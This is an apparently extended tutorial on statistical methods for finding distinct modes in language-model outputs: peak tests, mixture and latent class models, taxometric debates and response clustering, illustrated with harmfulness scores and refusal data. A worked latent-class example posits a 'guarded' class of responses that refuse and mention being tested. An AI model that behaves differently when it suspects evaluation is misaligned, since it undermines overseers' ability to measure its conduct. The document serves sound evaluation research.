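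Silverman suspected that the test was conservative, and later work confirmed it. Cheng and Hall cite a calculation that a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% is really 1%, even in very large samples. The test can also give inconsistent results. On the stamp data, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.394 for "at most two peaks" and 0.002 for "at most six", although any distribution with at most two peaks also has at most six.

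The Hall–York correction fixes the conservatism for k = 1. It multiplies the critical bandwidth by about 1.13 at the 5% level and counts peaks only within an interval chosen beforehand, which limits the effect of stray values. It can still fail badly when the tails are heavy. *A Comparison of Statistical Tools for Identifying Modality in Body Mass Distributions* (Xu, Bedrick and colleagues, 2014) applied it to a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with heavy tails. At the 5% level, it wrongly rejected a single peak in 42% of samples of size 50 and 65% of samples of size 200. This is a serious problem for safety evaluations, which often need to distinguish a small harmful mode from a heavy tail.

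### The excess-mass test

The excess-mass test looks for intervals that contain more of the data than their length would justify. For a chosen density λ and k separate intervals C₁, …, C_k, the excess mass is

E_k(λ) = max Σ [share of samples in Cⱼ − λ × length of Cⱼ]

The test statistic is the largest value of E₂(λ) − E₁(λ) over all λ. In the harmfulness example, the largest difference occurs at λ = 0.025. Two intervals, from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10, contain all the samples and have a total length of 4, so E₂ is 1 − 0.025 × 4 = 0.9. The best single interval gives 0.75, whether it covers the whole range or only the larger group, so the statistic is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. The statistic is also the smallest share of the samples that would have to move to leave a single peak, here by filling the gap. For a single score, it is twice the dip, so the two tests differ only in how analysts calibrate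 them.

Cheng and Hall found a better calibration than the uniform distribution. In large samples from a single-peaked distribution, the behaviour of the statistic depends on only one unknown, the sharpness of the peak. They estimate the sharpness from the data, choose a beta, normal or Student t distribution with the same sharpness, and simulate samples from it. For 200 normally distributed observations and a nominal rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate was 4.8%. The calibration works less well for some other shapes, and the rate was 13.6% on one of the ten single-peaked distributions that Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues tried.

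Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues instead simulate from the data's density estimate at the critical bandwidth, after adjusting its curvature at the peaks and valleys. On the same distribution, this reduced the false-alarm rate to 8.8% with 200 observations and 4.6% with 1,000. Their version can also test for higher numbers of peaks, such as two against more than two. On the stamps, it rejected one, two and three peaks but not four (p = 0.506). Earlier researchers had settled on seven using Silverman's test with a loose stopping rule.

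The following results come from their simulations with 200 observations and a nominal rate of 5%. They show how often each test reported more than one peak:

| True distribution | Dip | Silverman | Hall–York | Excess mass, Cheng and Hall | Excess mass, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad peak | 0% | 0% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Two equally large groups with clear peaks | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
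| A narrow group and an equally large broad one | 49% | 3% | 91% | 93% | 75% |
| A distant group with 5% of the data | 0% | 37% | 100% | 5% | 28% |

The last row most resembles a rare harmful mode, and only the Hall–York test detected it reliably, although the test had the correct interval and the data had no heavy tail. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern for a large central group with a 10% group on each side. With 200 observations, the Hall–York test detected more than one peak 49% of the time, while Cheng and Hall's test did so 2% of the time.

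### Why the bimodality coefficient misleads

Some analysts use a quicker measure, the bimodality coefficient:

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, measures how heavy its tails are. A uniform distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.56, and analysts often treat anything higher as a sign of two peaks. The threshold fails in both directions:

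| Distribution | Peaks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 | 0.33 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.56 |
| Square of a standard normal variable | 1 | 0.60 |
| Equal groups centred on 35 and 65, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 90% centred on 20 and 10% on 60, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Any yes-or-no variable | two values | 1.00 |

The coefficient should not serve as a test for more than one peak. The exponential distribution has only one peak, at zero, yet it scores exactly 5/9, because its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9. The square of a standard normal variable also has one peak, but it is more skewed and scores higher. Harmfulness scores often have this kind of shape, with most responses near zero and a long tail. A yes-or-no variable always scores 1, whether the split is 50 to 50 or 99 to 1, so the coefficient gives no information about such variables.

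### Two components can form one peak

Even a perfect test for peaks would miss some real groups, because two equally common bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, as stated in the first section. This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. If the centres are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and their sum has a single peak there. If they are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, and their sum has a valley there with a peak on either side.

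With a standard deviation of 10, groups centred on 40 and 55 therefore form one peak, at 47.5. Groups centred on 30 and 70 form two, and the valley between them is about a quarter as high as the peaks. Unequal groups must be further apart to form two peaks. A group with 10% of the outputs must be about 3.3 standard deviations from the other group to form its own peak, and one with 1% must be about 4.1 away.

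Fitting a mixture model can reveal components that overlap too much to form separate peaks, but it can also favour two components when the data do not come from two states. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) compares this approach with the dip test on simulated language-model data. The dip test rejected a single peak in 18 of 600 datasets with two underlying states, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score for comparing fitted models, favoured two components in 412. However, BIC also favoured two components in 5,577 of 12,000 datasets in which the response was graded rather than two-state, while the dip test did not reject a single peak in any of them.

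### Whole-number scores

Judge models usually give whole-number scores, but all these tests assume continuous data, in which ties practically never occur. Under the dip test's definition, the cumulative distribution of single-peaked data can jump only at the peak. With whole-number data it jumps at every score, so the dip is at least half the share of the second most common score. If a judge scores 200 samples and gives half of them a 5, a quarter a 4 and a quarter a 6, the scores have one peak in any ordinary sense, but the dip is 0.125, more than three times the 5% threshold. Maechler gives an extreme case in which four values, 0, 0, 1 and 1, produce a p-value of zero.

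The bandwidth test has a similar problem. Two equally common neighbouring whole numbers remain separate peaks until the bandwidth reaches half a point, by the two-standard-deviation rule. The simulated samples come from a smooth curve and have no ties, so they may need less smoothing than the real data, which would make the real data look multimodal.

One remedy is to add random noise as wide as the rounding step. The stamp measurements also contained repeated values, so Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.0005 mm in either direction before testing them. For whole-number scores, the noise should lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The scores of 4, 5 and 6 then become three adjoining blocks that together have one peak. Because the p-value depends on the noise, the evaluator should repeat the test with several random draws of noise and report the range of p-values.

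The *multimode* software (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2018) adds such noise automatically for its excess-mass tests, using the smallest gap between distinct values as the width. This can be too narrow for judge scores. If a judge scores from 0 to 100 and mostly gives multiples of 5, a single 71 beside a 70 reduces the width to one point, and each multiple of 5 remains a separate peak. Rounding all scores to the nearest 5 and then adding noise five points wide avoids this.

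Another remedy is to compare the counts in two bands of scores, such as 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. If the only peak lies below 5, each score of 5 or more has at most an even chance of being 8 or higher, as the previous section showed for a steadily thinning tail. Twenty scores of 8 to 10 and none of 5 to 7 therefore give a p-value of at most 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The comparison also works for rare modes: ten high scores and no intermediate ones among 1,000 samples give a p-value of about 0.001, whereas the dip test would need roughly 10,000 samples to detect a 1% mode. The evaluator must fix the two bands beforehand and make them equally wide. The comparison also assumes that the judge has no bias towards particular numbers, which the section on artefacts covers.

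### Choosing a test

The choice depends mainly on the size of the smaller mode and the kind of score:

- **Whole-number scores:** compare counts in bands fixed beforehand, or add noise before using another test.
- **Two common modes, each with at least a fifth of the samples:** use the excess-mass test of Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues.
- **A small mode far from the rest:** use the Hall–York test on a fixed interval, then compare bands in new samples to rule out a heavy tail or a few stray values.
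- **A setting where false alarms are costly:** use the dip test, and treat a significant result as strong evidence but a non-significant one as weak evidence of a single peak.
- **Groups that may overlap:** fit a mixture model, as the next section describes.

Running several of these tests and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate, and so does testing many prompts. With 100 prompts that each have a single peak, a well-calibrated test at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

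## Fitting mixture models and latent class models

Two groups can overlap so much that their scores form a single peak. A mixture model can still find them, because it describes the groups themselves. With K components, the formula from the first section becomes:

f(x) = w₁ f(x; θ₁) + … + w_K f(x; θ_K)

The mixing weights w add up to one, and θₖ contains the parameters of component k, such as the centre and width of a bell curve. The analyst chooses K and the shape of the components, and software estimates the weights and parameters. The software returns K components even when the data contain no groups, so a good fit is weak evidence of groups until the analyst has compared it with the fit of a reasonable model without groups.

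The following example runs through the first half of this section. An evaluator samples each of 100 prompts ten times and counts the failures:

| Failures in ten samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Of the 1,000 samples, 165 are failures (16.5%). The unit of analysis is the prompt, so any components are kinds of prompt, not kinds of response to one prompt.

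### The EM algorithm

If the evaluator knew which prompts belonged to which group, each group's failure rate would be a simple division. If the evaluator knew the rates, it would be easy to work out which group each prompt probably belonged to. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

1. Guess the weights and the failure rates.
2. For each prompt, compute the probability that it belongs to each group, given the current values.
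3. Set each group's weight to the average of these probabilities. Set its rate to its failures divided by its samples, counting each prompt in proportion to its probability of belonging.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

With two groups, the probability that a prompt with x failures belongs to the group with the high failure rate p_H is

r(x) = w p_Hˣ (1 − p_H)¹⁰⁻ˣ / [w p_Hˣ (1 − p_H)¹⁰⁻ˣ + (1 − w) p_Lˣ (1 − p_L)¹⁰⁻ˣ]

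where w is that group's weight and p_L is the other group's rate. Suppose the evaluator starts with equal weights and rates of 10% and 60%. A prompt with no failures then has a 0.03% probability of belonging to the high group, a prompt with two failures has 5%, and a prompt with eight or more has practically 100%. Step 3 turns these probabilities into a weight of 15.4% for the high group and rates of 3.5% and 88.3%. After a second round the weight is 15% and the rates are 3.5% and 90%, and further rounds change almost nothing.

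EM never lowers the likelihood, so it can get stuck. If both rates start at 16.5%, every prompt gets the same probability of belonging to the high group, and the estimates never change. With more components, EM can also stop at less obvious points called local optima, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. The usual remedy is to start from many random guesses and keep the best result. *Evidence of symptom profiles consistent with posttraumatic stress disorder*, for example, describes a run with 500 random starts. If only one start reaches the highest likelihood, the solution may be unstable, or the search may have missed a better one.

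When the components are bell curves, one centred on a single value can narrow towards zero width, which makes the likelihood grow without limit. This happens easily with judge models' whole-number scores, because many samples have exactly the same score. Setting a minimum width prevents it.

### Choosing the number of components

More components always fit at least as well, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a price for each parameter:

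BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

Here L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is the number of free parameters and N is the number of units. With 100 prompts, each parameter costs 4.6 points. A single failure rate for all prompts has one parameter and a BIC of about 900. Two groups have three parameters, one weight and two rates, and a BIC of about 455. Analysts usually regard a difference of ten points as strong evidence, so 445 points looks overwhelming. (These figures leave out the binomial coefficient, the number of orders in which the failures could occur. Software that includes it gives BICs 191 points lower for every model of these data, which leaves the differences unchanged.)

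A third group would add two parameters and raise the BIC penalty by 9.2 points. Even a model that reproduced the counts exactly would lower −2 ln L by only 4.9 points, so BIC is lowest at two groups.

A significance test is the other common guide to the number of groups. Twice the gain in log-likelihood usually follows a chi-square distribution under the null, which gives the p-value. For mixtures, this p-value is invalid. The one-group model is the two-group model with one weight set to zero, which is at the edge of the weight's possible range. The second group's rate then has no effect on the data. The chi-square result assumes that neither of these happens. *Latent class profile model with time-dependent covariates* gives a different reason, that models with different numbers of classes are not nested, but this is not quite right because the smaller model is a special case of the larger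 one.

The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test replaces the table with simulation:

1. Fit models with K − 1 and K components, and record twice the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate many datasets from the fitted model with K − 1 components.
3. Fit both models to each simulated dataset and record the same gain.
4. Take the share of simulated gains at least as large as the real one as the p-value.

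The chi-square and bootstrapped p-values can disagree badly. In *Coping with online racism*, a latent class study of how people respond to racism on the internet, adding a fourth class gave a test statistic of 24.80 for six extra parameters. A chi-square table would give p < 0.001, but the bootstrapped p-value was 0.308, and BIC also supported three classes.

*Evidence for proposed ICD-11 PTSD and complex PTSD* cites simulations in which BIC and the bootstrapped test were both consistent guides to the number of classes. But finding the right number of classes when classes exist is easier than telling classes from a continuum. In the 100-prompt example, both methods would reject a single failure rate, but hardly any real set of prompts has one. The relevant comparison is therefore with a model in which prompts differ without falling into groups.

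### A fair rival: failure rates that vary smoothly

The beta-binomial model gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible smooth curve between 0 and 1. The probability of x failures in n samples is

P(x) = C(n, x) B(x + α, n − x + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, x) is the binomial coefficient, B is the beta function, and α and β set the curve's shape. This is a standard model for repeated samples from language models. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used it to predict how many problems a model would solve, or how many attacks would succeed, after many more attempts than they had sampled. It tracked the true figures, measured with 10,000 samples per problem, more closely than earlier methods did. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the same approach to ten samples per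 question, to allow for differences between questions that its main model does not explain.

In the 100-prompt example the best fit has α ≈ 0.13 and β ≈ 0.57, and its BIC is about 490. The two-group model is still ahead, but its margin has shrunk from 445 points to about 35. Most of the apparent evidence for two groups was only evidence that prompts differ. The expected counts show where the remaining 35 points come from:

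| Failures in ten samples | Observed prompts | One rate | Two groups | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 16.5 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 29.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 to 7 | 0 | 22.0 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| 8 to 10 | 15 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

With both α and β below 1, the fitted beta curve is highest at its two ends, so the rival beta-binomial model predicts many prompts that almost never fail and some that almost always do. It fits poorly in the middle, where it predicts 14 or 15 prompts with three to seven failures and there are none. If the middle had contained that many prompts, the beta-binomial would have been the better model, even though the counts would still have been high at both ends.

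A bootstrapped test can also use this fairer null. The evaluator simulates datasets from the fitted beta-binomial, fits both models to each, and checks how often the two-group model fits better by 35 points or more.

Such a comparison needs more samples per prompt than fitting the groups does. With three samples per prompt, the expected counts depend only on the averages of p, p² and p³ across prompts, where p is a prompt's failure rate. Two groups can match those three averages for any distribution of rates, so a two-group model can fit the expected counts exactly even when the rates vary continuously. Three samples per prompt are therefore enough to estimate two groups if the evaluator already assumes they exist, but testing whether they exist takes at least four, and in practice closer to the ten used here.

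Real data can seem to need separate groups when they do not. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of failing prompts doubled between the five-sample and 150-sample runs. A beta distribution that matches the five-sample results predicts about 1,450 failing prompts in the longer run, and they observed 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, the same calculation predicts about 210, and they observed 290. A smooth spread of failure rates therefore accounts for most of the increase. The underestimate for Gemma could mean that more prompts have very low failure rates than a beta distribution predicts, or that the automatic labels contain errors.

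Their data also show that prompts with identical counts can differ in their risk of failure. Among the Qwen prompts with no failures in five samples, 16.0% failed at least once in 150. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the wording of the prompts and ranked them by predicted risk, and 40.8% of those in the top tenth failed at least once in 150. A mixture model fitted to counts alone would have given all of these prompts the same group membership probabilities.

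### When rates vary within groups

Prompts can fall into real groups and still vary within them, which makes a mixture of plain binomials misleading. Zhang and Martinez fitted a two-group binomial mixture to their models' repeated judgements in 42 settings and compared the results with human labels. In all 42, the mixture's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (how often the judge model accepted a wrong answer) excluded the value computed from the human labels, and the mixture underestimated the total error rate, typically by 0.31. When rates vary widely within a group, many items have counts of 0 or 10, which the binomial mixture can fit only by treating them as two groups that the judge hardly ever gets wrong.

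Their remedy is to make each component a beta-binomial, which adds one parameter, the intraclass correlation ρ. On the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, this raised the coverage of the intervals from zero to 90%. In simulations with ten judgements per item, the beta-binomial model had a small bias in the total error rate when ρ was 0.5 (−0.016, against −0.087 for plain binomials), but both models had a large bias when ρ was 0.9 (−0.187 and −0.217, respectively). The 100-prompt example doesn't need the extra parameter, because the counts within each group vary no more than binomial counts would. Adding it would raise the BIC from 455 to about 460.

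How well the model recovers the groups depends mostly on how far apart the groups' rates are. In Zhang and Martinez's data, the fitted model ranked items no better than chance when the judge accepted correct answers less than 20 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and almost perfectly when the gap exceeded 80 points. Hand-labelling a tenth of the items cut the error in the estimated group sizes from 0.122 to 0.027 in the settings where the gap was positive, but did not improve the classification of individual items.

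An evaluator who doubts every assumption about the shape of the components can bound the weight instead of estimating it. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives bounds for repeated yes-or-no answers without assuming that the repetitions are independent. If the average rate is r̄, the high group's rate is at least a, and the low group's is at most 1 − b, then the high group's weight lies between (r̄ + b − 1)/b and r̄/a. In the 100-prompt example, if the evaluator assumes only that the high group fails at least 80% of the time and the low group at most 5%, the weight lies between 12% and 21%. This range is wide, and it depends on the assumed rates, which need support from outside the data, such as hand-labelled prompts.

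### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis applies the same idea to several coded features of each sample, which can separate kinds of response to a single prompt where one yes-or-no outcome cannot. Each latent class c has a weight π_c and, for each indicator j, an item probability q_jc, the chance that a sample in the class shows the feature. For J yes-or-no indicators y₁ to y_J, coded 1 or 0, the model is

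P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σ_c π_c Π_j q_jcʸʲ (1 − q_jc)¹⁻ʸʲ

where the exponents are the indicator yⱼ and its complement 1 − yⱼ. Multiplying the item probabilities is where local independence enters: within a class, knowing that a response hedges gives no information about whether it mentions being tested.

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 samples of one borderline request, codes five indicators in each, and obtains these estimates:

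| Indicator | "Guarded" class, 20% of samples | "Ordinary" class, 80% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90% | 10% |
| Hedges | 60% | 40% |
| Mentions being tested | 70% | 5% |
| Asks about the user's purpose | 40% | 10% |
| Suggests an alternative | 50% | 20% |

The evaluator chose the class names, and their meaning comes only from the item probabilities. The overall refusal rate is 26%, but almost a third of the refusals come from the ordinary class. The calculation that EM uses also classifies single samples, and it can separate responses that a plain refusal count would treat as the same. A response that refuses, mentions being tested and suggests an alternative, but neither hedges nor asks about purpose, has a 97% probability of belonging to the guarded class. A response that only refuses has a 16% probability, because the guarded class is smaller and its refusals usually come with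 other features.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) point out in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* that classification errors bias comparisons between classes when each sample is treated as certainly belonging to its most likely class. This would affect, for example, a test of whether guarded responses are longer. If two classes are equally large and 10% of each is assigned to the other, the observed difference between them is a fifth smaller than the true difference. Rafe and colleagues use the Bolck–Croon–Hagenaars method, which corrects the comparison for the estimated classification errors. In this example, that means dividing the observed difference by 0.8.

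Before fitting, the evaluator should check that the model has no more parameters than the data have independent frequencies. A model with K classes and J binary indicators has K − 1 class weights and K × J item probabilities, and the data have 2ᴶ − 1 independent frequencies. A model that passes this check can still be unidentified, as the earlier case of three classes and four indicators showed.

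After fitting, the evaluator should check for residual dependence, meaning associations between indicators that remain within the classes. For each pair of indicators, the evaluator compares the number of samples that show both with the number the model predicts. A large discrepancy means local independence fails for that pair. Small discrepancies are weaker evidence for the classes than they appear, because adding classes removes discrepancies whether or not the classes are real.

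Many researchers also set a minimum class size to avoid classes made up of a few odd cases. *Coping with online racism* uses 10% of the sample, and 5% is another common threshold. These rules suit surveys, where a tiny class is rarely useful, but in a safety evaluation they would discard the rare dangerous behaviour that the evaluator is looking for. A better rule is to require a minimum number of samples in the class and to check that a class with a similar profile appears in new samples.

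### An applied case: a million AI-generated personas

Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, applied the method to generated text on a very large scale. Their data were one million short descriptions of fictional Koreans, published by the chip company Nvidia. A dictionary of service names and phrases coded whether each persona mentioned viewing, discovering and sharing, interacting (playing games), reading or listening to digital content. The results were:

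| Classes | Free parameters | BIC | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,952,873 | – |
| 2 | 11 | 2,937,471 | 41.5% |
| 3 | 17 | 2,929,019 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 23 | 2,928,306 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 29 | 2,928,358 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 35 | not identifiable | – |

Five yes-or-no indicators give 32 patterns and 31 independent frequencies, so a six-class model, with 35 parameters, has no unique solution. Song and Hong therefore did not consider it, and they used the five-class model, with 29 parameters, only as a check. Only one random start reached the five-class model's best likelihood, whereas nine reached the best four-class solution.

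They chose four classes: viewing-centred (20.8% of personas), reading-centred (3.8%), listening-centred (2.1%) and low-mention (73.3%). With a million records, almost any extra class is statistically significant, and every likelihood-ratio test they ran gave p < 0.001. They had therefore decided beforehand to add a class only if it showed a new combination of features. They kept the listening class despite the 5% rule because it contained about 21,000 personas and had a distinct profile. The largest standardised residual for any pair of indicators was 0.68, so there was no sign of residual dependence.

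The study is careful, but it is weak evidence that the personas come in four kinds. Song and Hong write that the classes "do not guarantee that discrete groups exist", and they did not fit a model that had no classes but allowed the indicators to be related. Age alone could produce much of the pattern, since the share of personas that mentioned something other than viewing fell steadily from 49.4% among those under 30 to 2.3% at 70 and over. The classes also depend on the coding. With a dictionary of only unambiguous brand names, mentions of listening almost disappeared, and Song and Hong expected the listening class to disappear too. Even a clean split can be trivial. The two-class model assigned every persona with near certainty, but its smaller class held 41.5% of the personas, exactly the share that mentioned viewing, so the model had apparently just reproduced that indicator.

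### How one process turns into several components

Mixture models produce false groups for a few recurring reasons. With continuous scores, the most common is that the components have the wrong shape. Suppose a single process generates a model's responses, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short responses and a long tail. One bell curve fits these lengths badly, and two fit much better, with a narrow curve for the short responses and a broad one for the rest. With 200 samples, the BIC for two curves is lower by 80 points or more on average. An exponential distribution, which has only one parameter, would have a lower BIC than either, but the evaluator has to fit it to find this out.

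Collecting more data makes the problem worse. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) study Bayesian mixtures that estimate the number of components along with the other parameters. They prove that if the assumed component shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of components falls to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding components to correct small errors in shape. If the analyst sets a maximum, the estimate typically settles there. The result covers bell curves and many other shapes. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) had already warned that such estimates can be expected to grow without limit when bell curves are the wrong shape. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes wrong shapes as frequent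 in practice and perhaps unavoidable.

The theorem suggests a practical check, which is to fit the model to 100 samples, then 300, then 1,000. If the number of components keeps rising and the new ones sit close to the old ones, they are probably correcting for a component shape that fits the data poorly. A real but rare mode can also appear only in the larger samples, so the position of a new component matters as much as the count. It also helps to fit skewed distributions, such as the gamma or lognormal, and see whether the second component is still needed.

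With coded features, a false class usually comes from a pair of indicators that overlap. Suppose a model refuses in 30% of samples and apologises in 90% of its refusals but only 5% of its other responses. Three further indicators are unrelated to these or to each other. There is one process, and the apology is part of how the model refuses. With 500 samples, about 135 contain both a refusal and an apology, whereas a one-class model predicts about 46. A two-class model accounts for the excess and lowers the BIC by about 340 points. The mistake is visible in the item probabilities, because the two classes differ on refusing and apologising but are nearly identical on the other three indicators. Merging the two overlapping indicators, or fitting a model that links them directly, removes the false class.

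A continuum can also produce classes. If responses vary smoothly in caution, and every indicator becomes more likely as caution rises, the analysis will divide them into low, medium and high classes. Correlations between the indicators cannot reveal this, because two classes and a single continuous trait give covariances of the same form. With two classes, the covariance between indicators i and j is π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ, where π is the weight of one class and dᵢ is the difference between the classes' item probabilities for indicator i. With a continuous trait, it is also a constant for i multiplied by a constant for j. Classes that differ only in degree are a sign that the responses may lie on a continuum. In *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, the researchers found clusters that differed in severity, so they tested whether a continuum would fit better.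 An evaluator can fit a latent trait model, in which each indicator's log-odds rise linearly with an unobserved score, and compare its BIC with that of the class model. With five indicators, the trait model has ten parameters and the two-class model has 11, so BIC penalises them almost equally.

Researchers seldom report finding a single class, which would mean there are no distinct subgroups. *Latent class/profile analysis in research on school bullying behavior patterns* reviews 113 studies, of which 89 chose three or four classes and none chose one. Studies that found only one class may have gone unpublished. Even so, a method that usually returns three or four classes is a weak test of whether distinct subgroups exist.

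### The debate over categories and continua in psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a condition such as depression is a category, which a person either has or does not have, or the far end of a continuum. Paul Meehl and his co-workers developed taxometric methods to decide between the two. They called a real category with distinct boundaries a taxon, as *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains.

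One such method is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". The analyst sorts people by one indicator, splits the ordering at successive points, and at each cut subtracts the average of a second indicator below the cut from its average above. If there are two groups, the difference is largest where the cut best separates them, so a graph of the differences has a hump. If people vary along a continuum instead, the graph usually dips in the middle and rises towards the ends. Early researchers judged the graphs by eye. Later researchers simulated categorical and continuous data with the same general properties as the real data, and computed an index of which simulated graph the real one resembled more.

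Simulating both alternatives changed the field's conclusions. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 311 findings, of which 38.9% supported categories. The share was much lower in more recent studies. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, examined 317 findings that used the comparison index, and those supporting continua outnumbered those supporting categories five to one. Studies with the index were 4.88 times more likely to support a continuum than studies without it, after adjusting for the topic studied. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues concluded that many of the earlier categories were spurious. A few candidate categories remained, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

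Even the surviving cases may depend on how researchers chose their participants. In *Categories or dimensions*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 taxometric analyses of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. Of the 31 analyses that probably combined separately recruited groups, such as patients and volunteers, 20 supported categories, compared with only 8 of the other 54.

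Toffalini and colleagues then simulated the effect. They generated a single continuous trait with three indicators, drew 1,000 people from the whole population, and added 1,000 from the top 1%. The taxometric index strongly favoured categories in all 1,000 repetitions, and a mixture of two bell curves typically fit better than a single one by 549 BIC points. When they drew all 2,000 people from the whole population, the single bell curve fit better by about 30 BIC points on average, and the taxometric index leaned towards a continuum but was often inconclusive.

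Evaluators of language models make the same mistake when they combine everyday requests with prompts chosen because they had already made a model misbehave. The failure rates then tend to form two groups, even if the full range of prompts would show a continuum. In the 100-prompt example, the 35-point advantage for two groups would be little evidence of real groups if 15 of the prompts came from a collection of known attacks, and much stronger evidence if all 100 were randomly sampled from one source.

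Behaviour can vary along a continuum and still have distinct subtypes. *Problematic use of the Internet is a unidimensional quasi-trait* describes one dimension with impulsive and compulsive subtypes, and a model's caution could likewise vary smoothly while its refusals took two distinct forms. A continuum can also have a cut-off. Toffalini and colleagues note that doctors can justify a treatment threshold by severity and expected benefit, even if there is no natural boundary at that point. An evaluator can likewise set a limit on harmfulness, but should justify it by the harm it prevents and not call the responses above it a separate mode.

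## Clustering free-text responses

All the methods so far start from a score or from features that the evaluator chose in advance. With free text, the evaluator may have several hundred responses to a prompt and no idea what kinds to expect. Clustering sorts the responses into groups, which may or may not match behavioural modes. The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Represent each response in a form that a program can compare with the others.
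2. Group similar responses.
3. Choose the number of groups, or a setting that determines it.
4. Name each group after reading members picked at random, and write a definition that someone else could apply.
5. Test the groups on fresh samples that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Three ways to represent a response

The most common representation is an embedding, a vector that usually contains several hundred numbers or more. Analysts compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

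cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Embeddings take little compute and need no list of categories, but they reflect a text's topic, language, length and format as well as the behaviour under study. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) embedded five models' responses to ten tasks, and the responses grouped by task in their plots. An evaluator should therefore cluster the responses to each prompt separately. Even then, a refusal that restates the request in detail may lie closer to a compliant answer than to a one-line refusal.

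Low similarity can also come from incoherent text. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) found in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* that two of Google's smallest Gemma models seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque only because much of their output was incoherent.

Entailment is a stricter test of shared meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A model trained for the purpose compares answers in pairs, and two answers belong together if each entails the other. Semantic entropy, a method for detecting made-up answers, measures how widely the samples spread over the resulting groups. If pⱼ is the share of samples in group j, its simplest form is

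H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, each time in different words. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, while grouping by meaning gives 0.90. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of categories, which is how many equally common categories would have the same entropy. Grouping by meaning lowers this number from 10 to about 2.5.

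Mutual entailment suits short factual answers. "I can't help with that because it is illegal" entails "I can't help with that", but not the reverse, so these two refusals would fall into different groups. Long responses nearly always differ in some detail, so each may end up in its own group.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) groups answers by cosine similarity instead. The first answer starts a group, and every remaining answer whose similarity to it reaches a threshold joins. The first answer left over starts the next group. This is fast, but the result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the similarities are 0.85 for A and B, 0.85 for B and C, and 0.70 for A and C. Starting from B puts all three answers in one group, while starting from A leaves C in a group of its own.

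Azizi also separates variation caused by an ambiguous question from variation that remains once the question is clear. The model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one several times. The average entropy of the answers within each version measures the remaining variation, and the rest of the total entropy comes from differences between versions. South Africa, for example, has a different capital for each of its three branches of government. If three versions each name a different branch and the model always answers correctly, the total entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, and the entropy within versions is zero, so the three groups of answers come entirely from the question's ambiguity. An evaluator can use the same check on a risky prompt that a model might read as either innocent or harmful.

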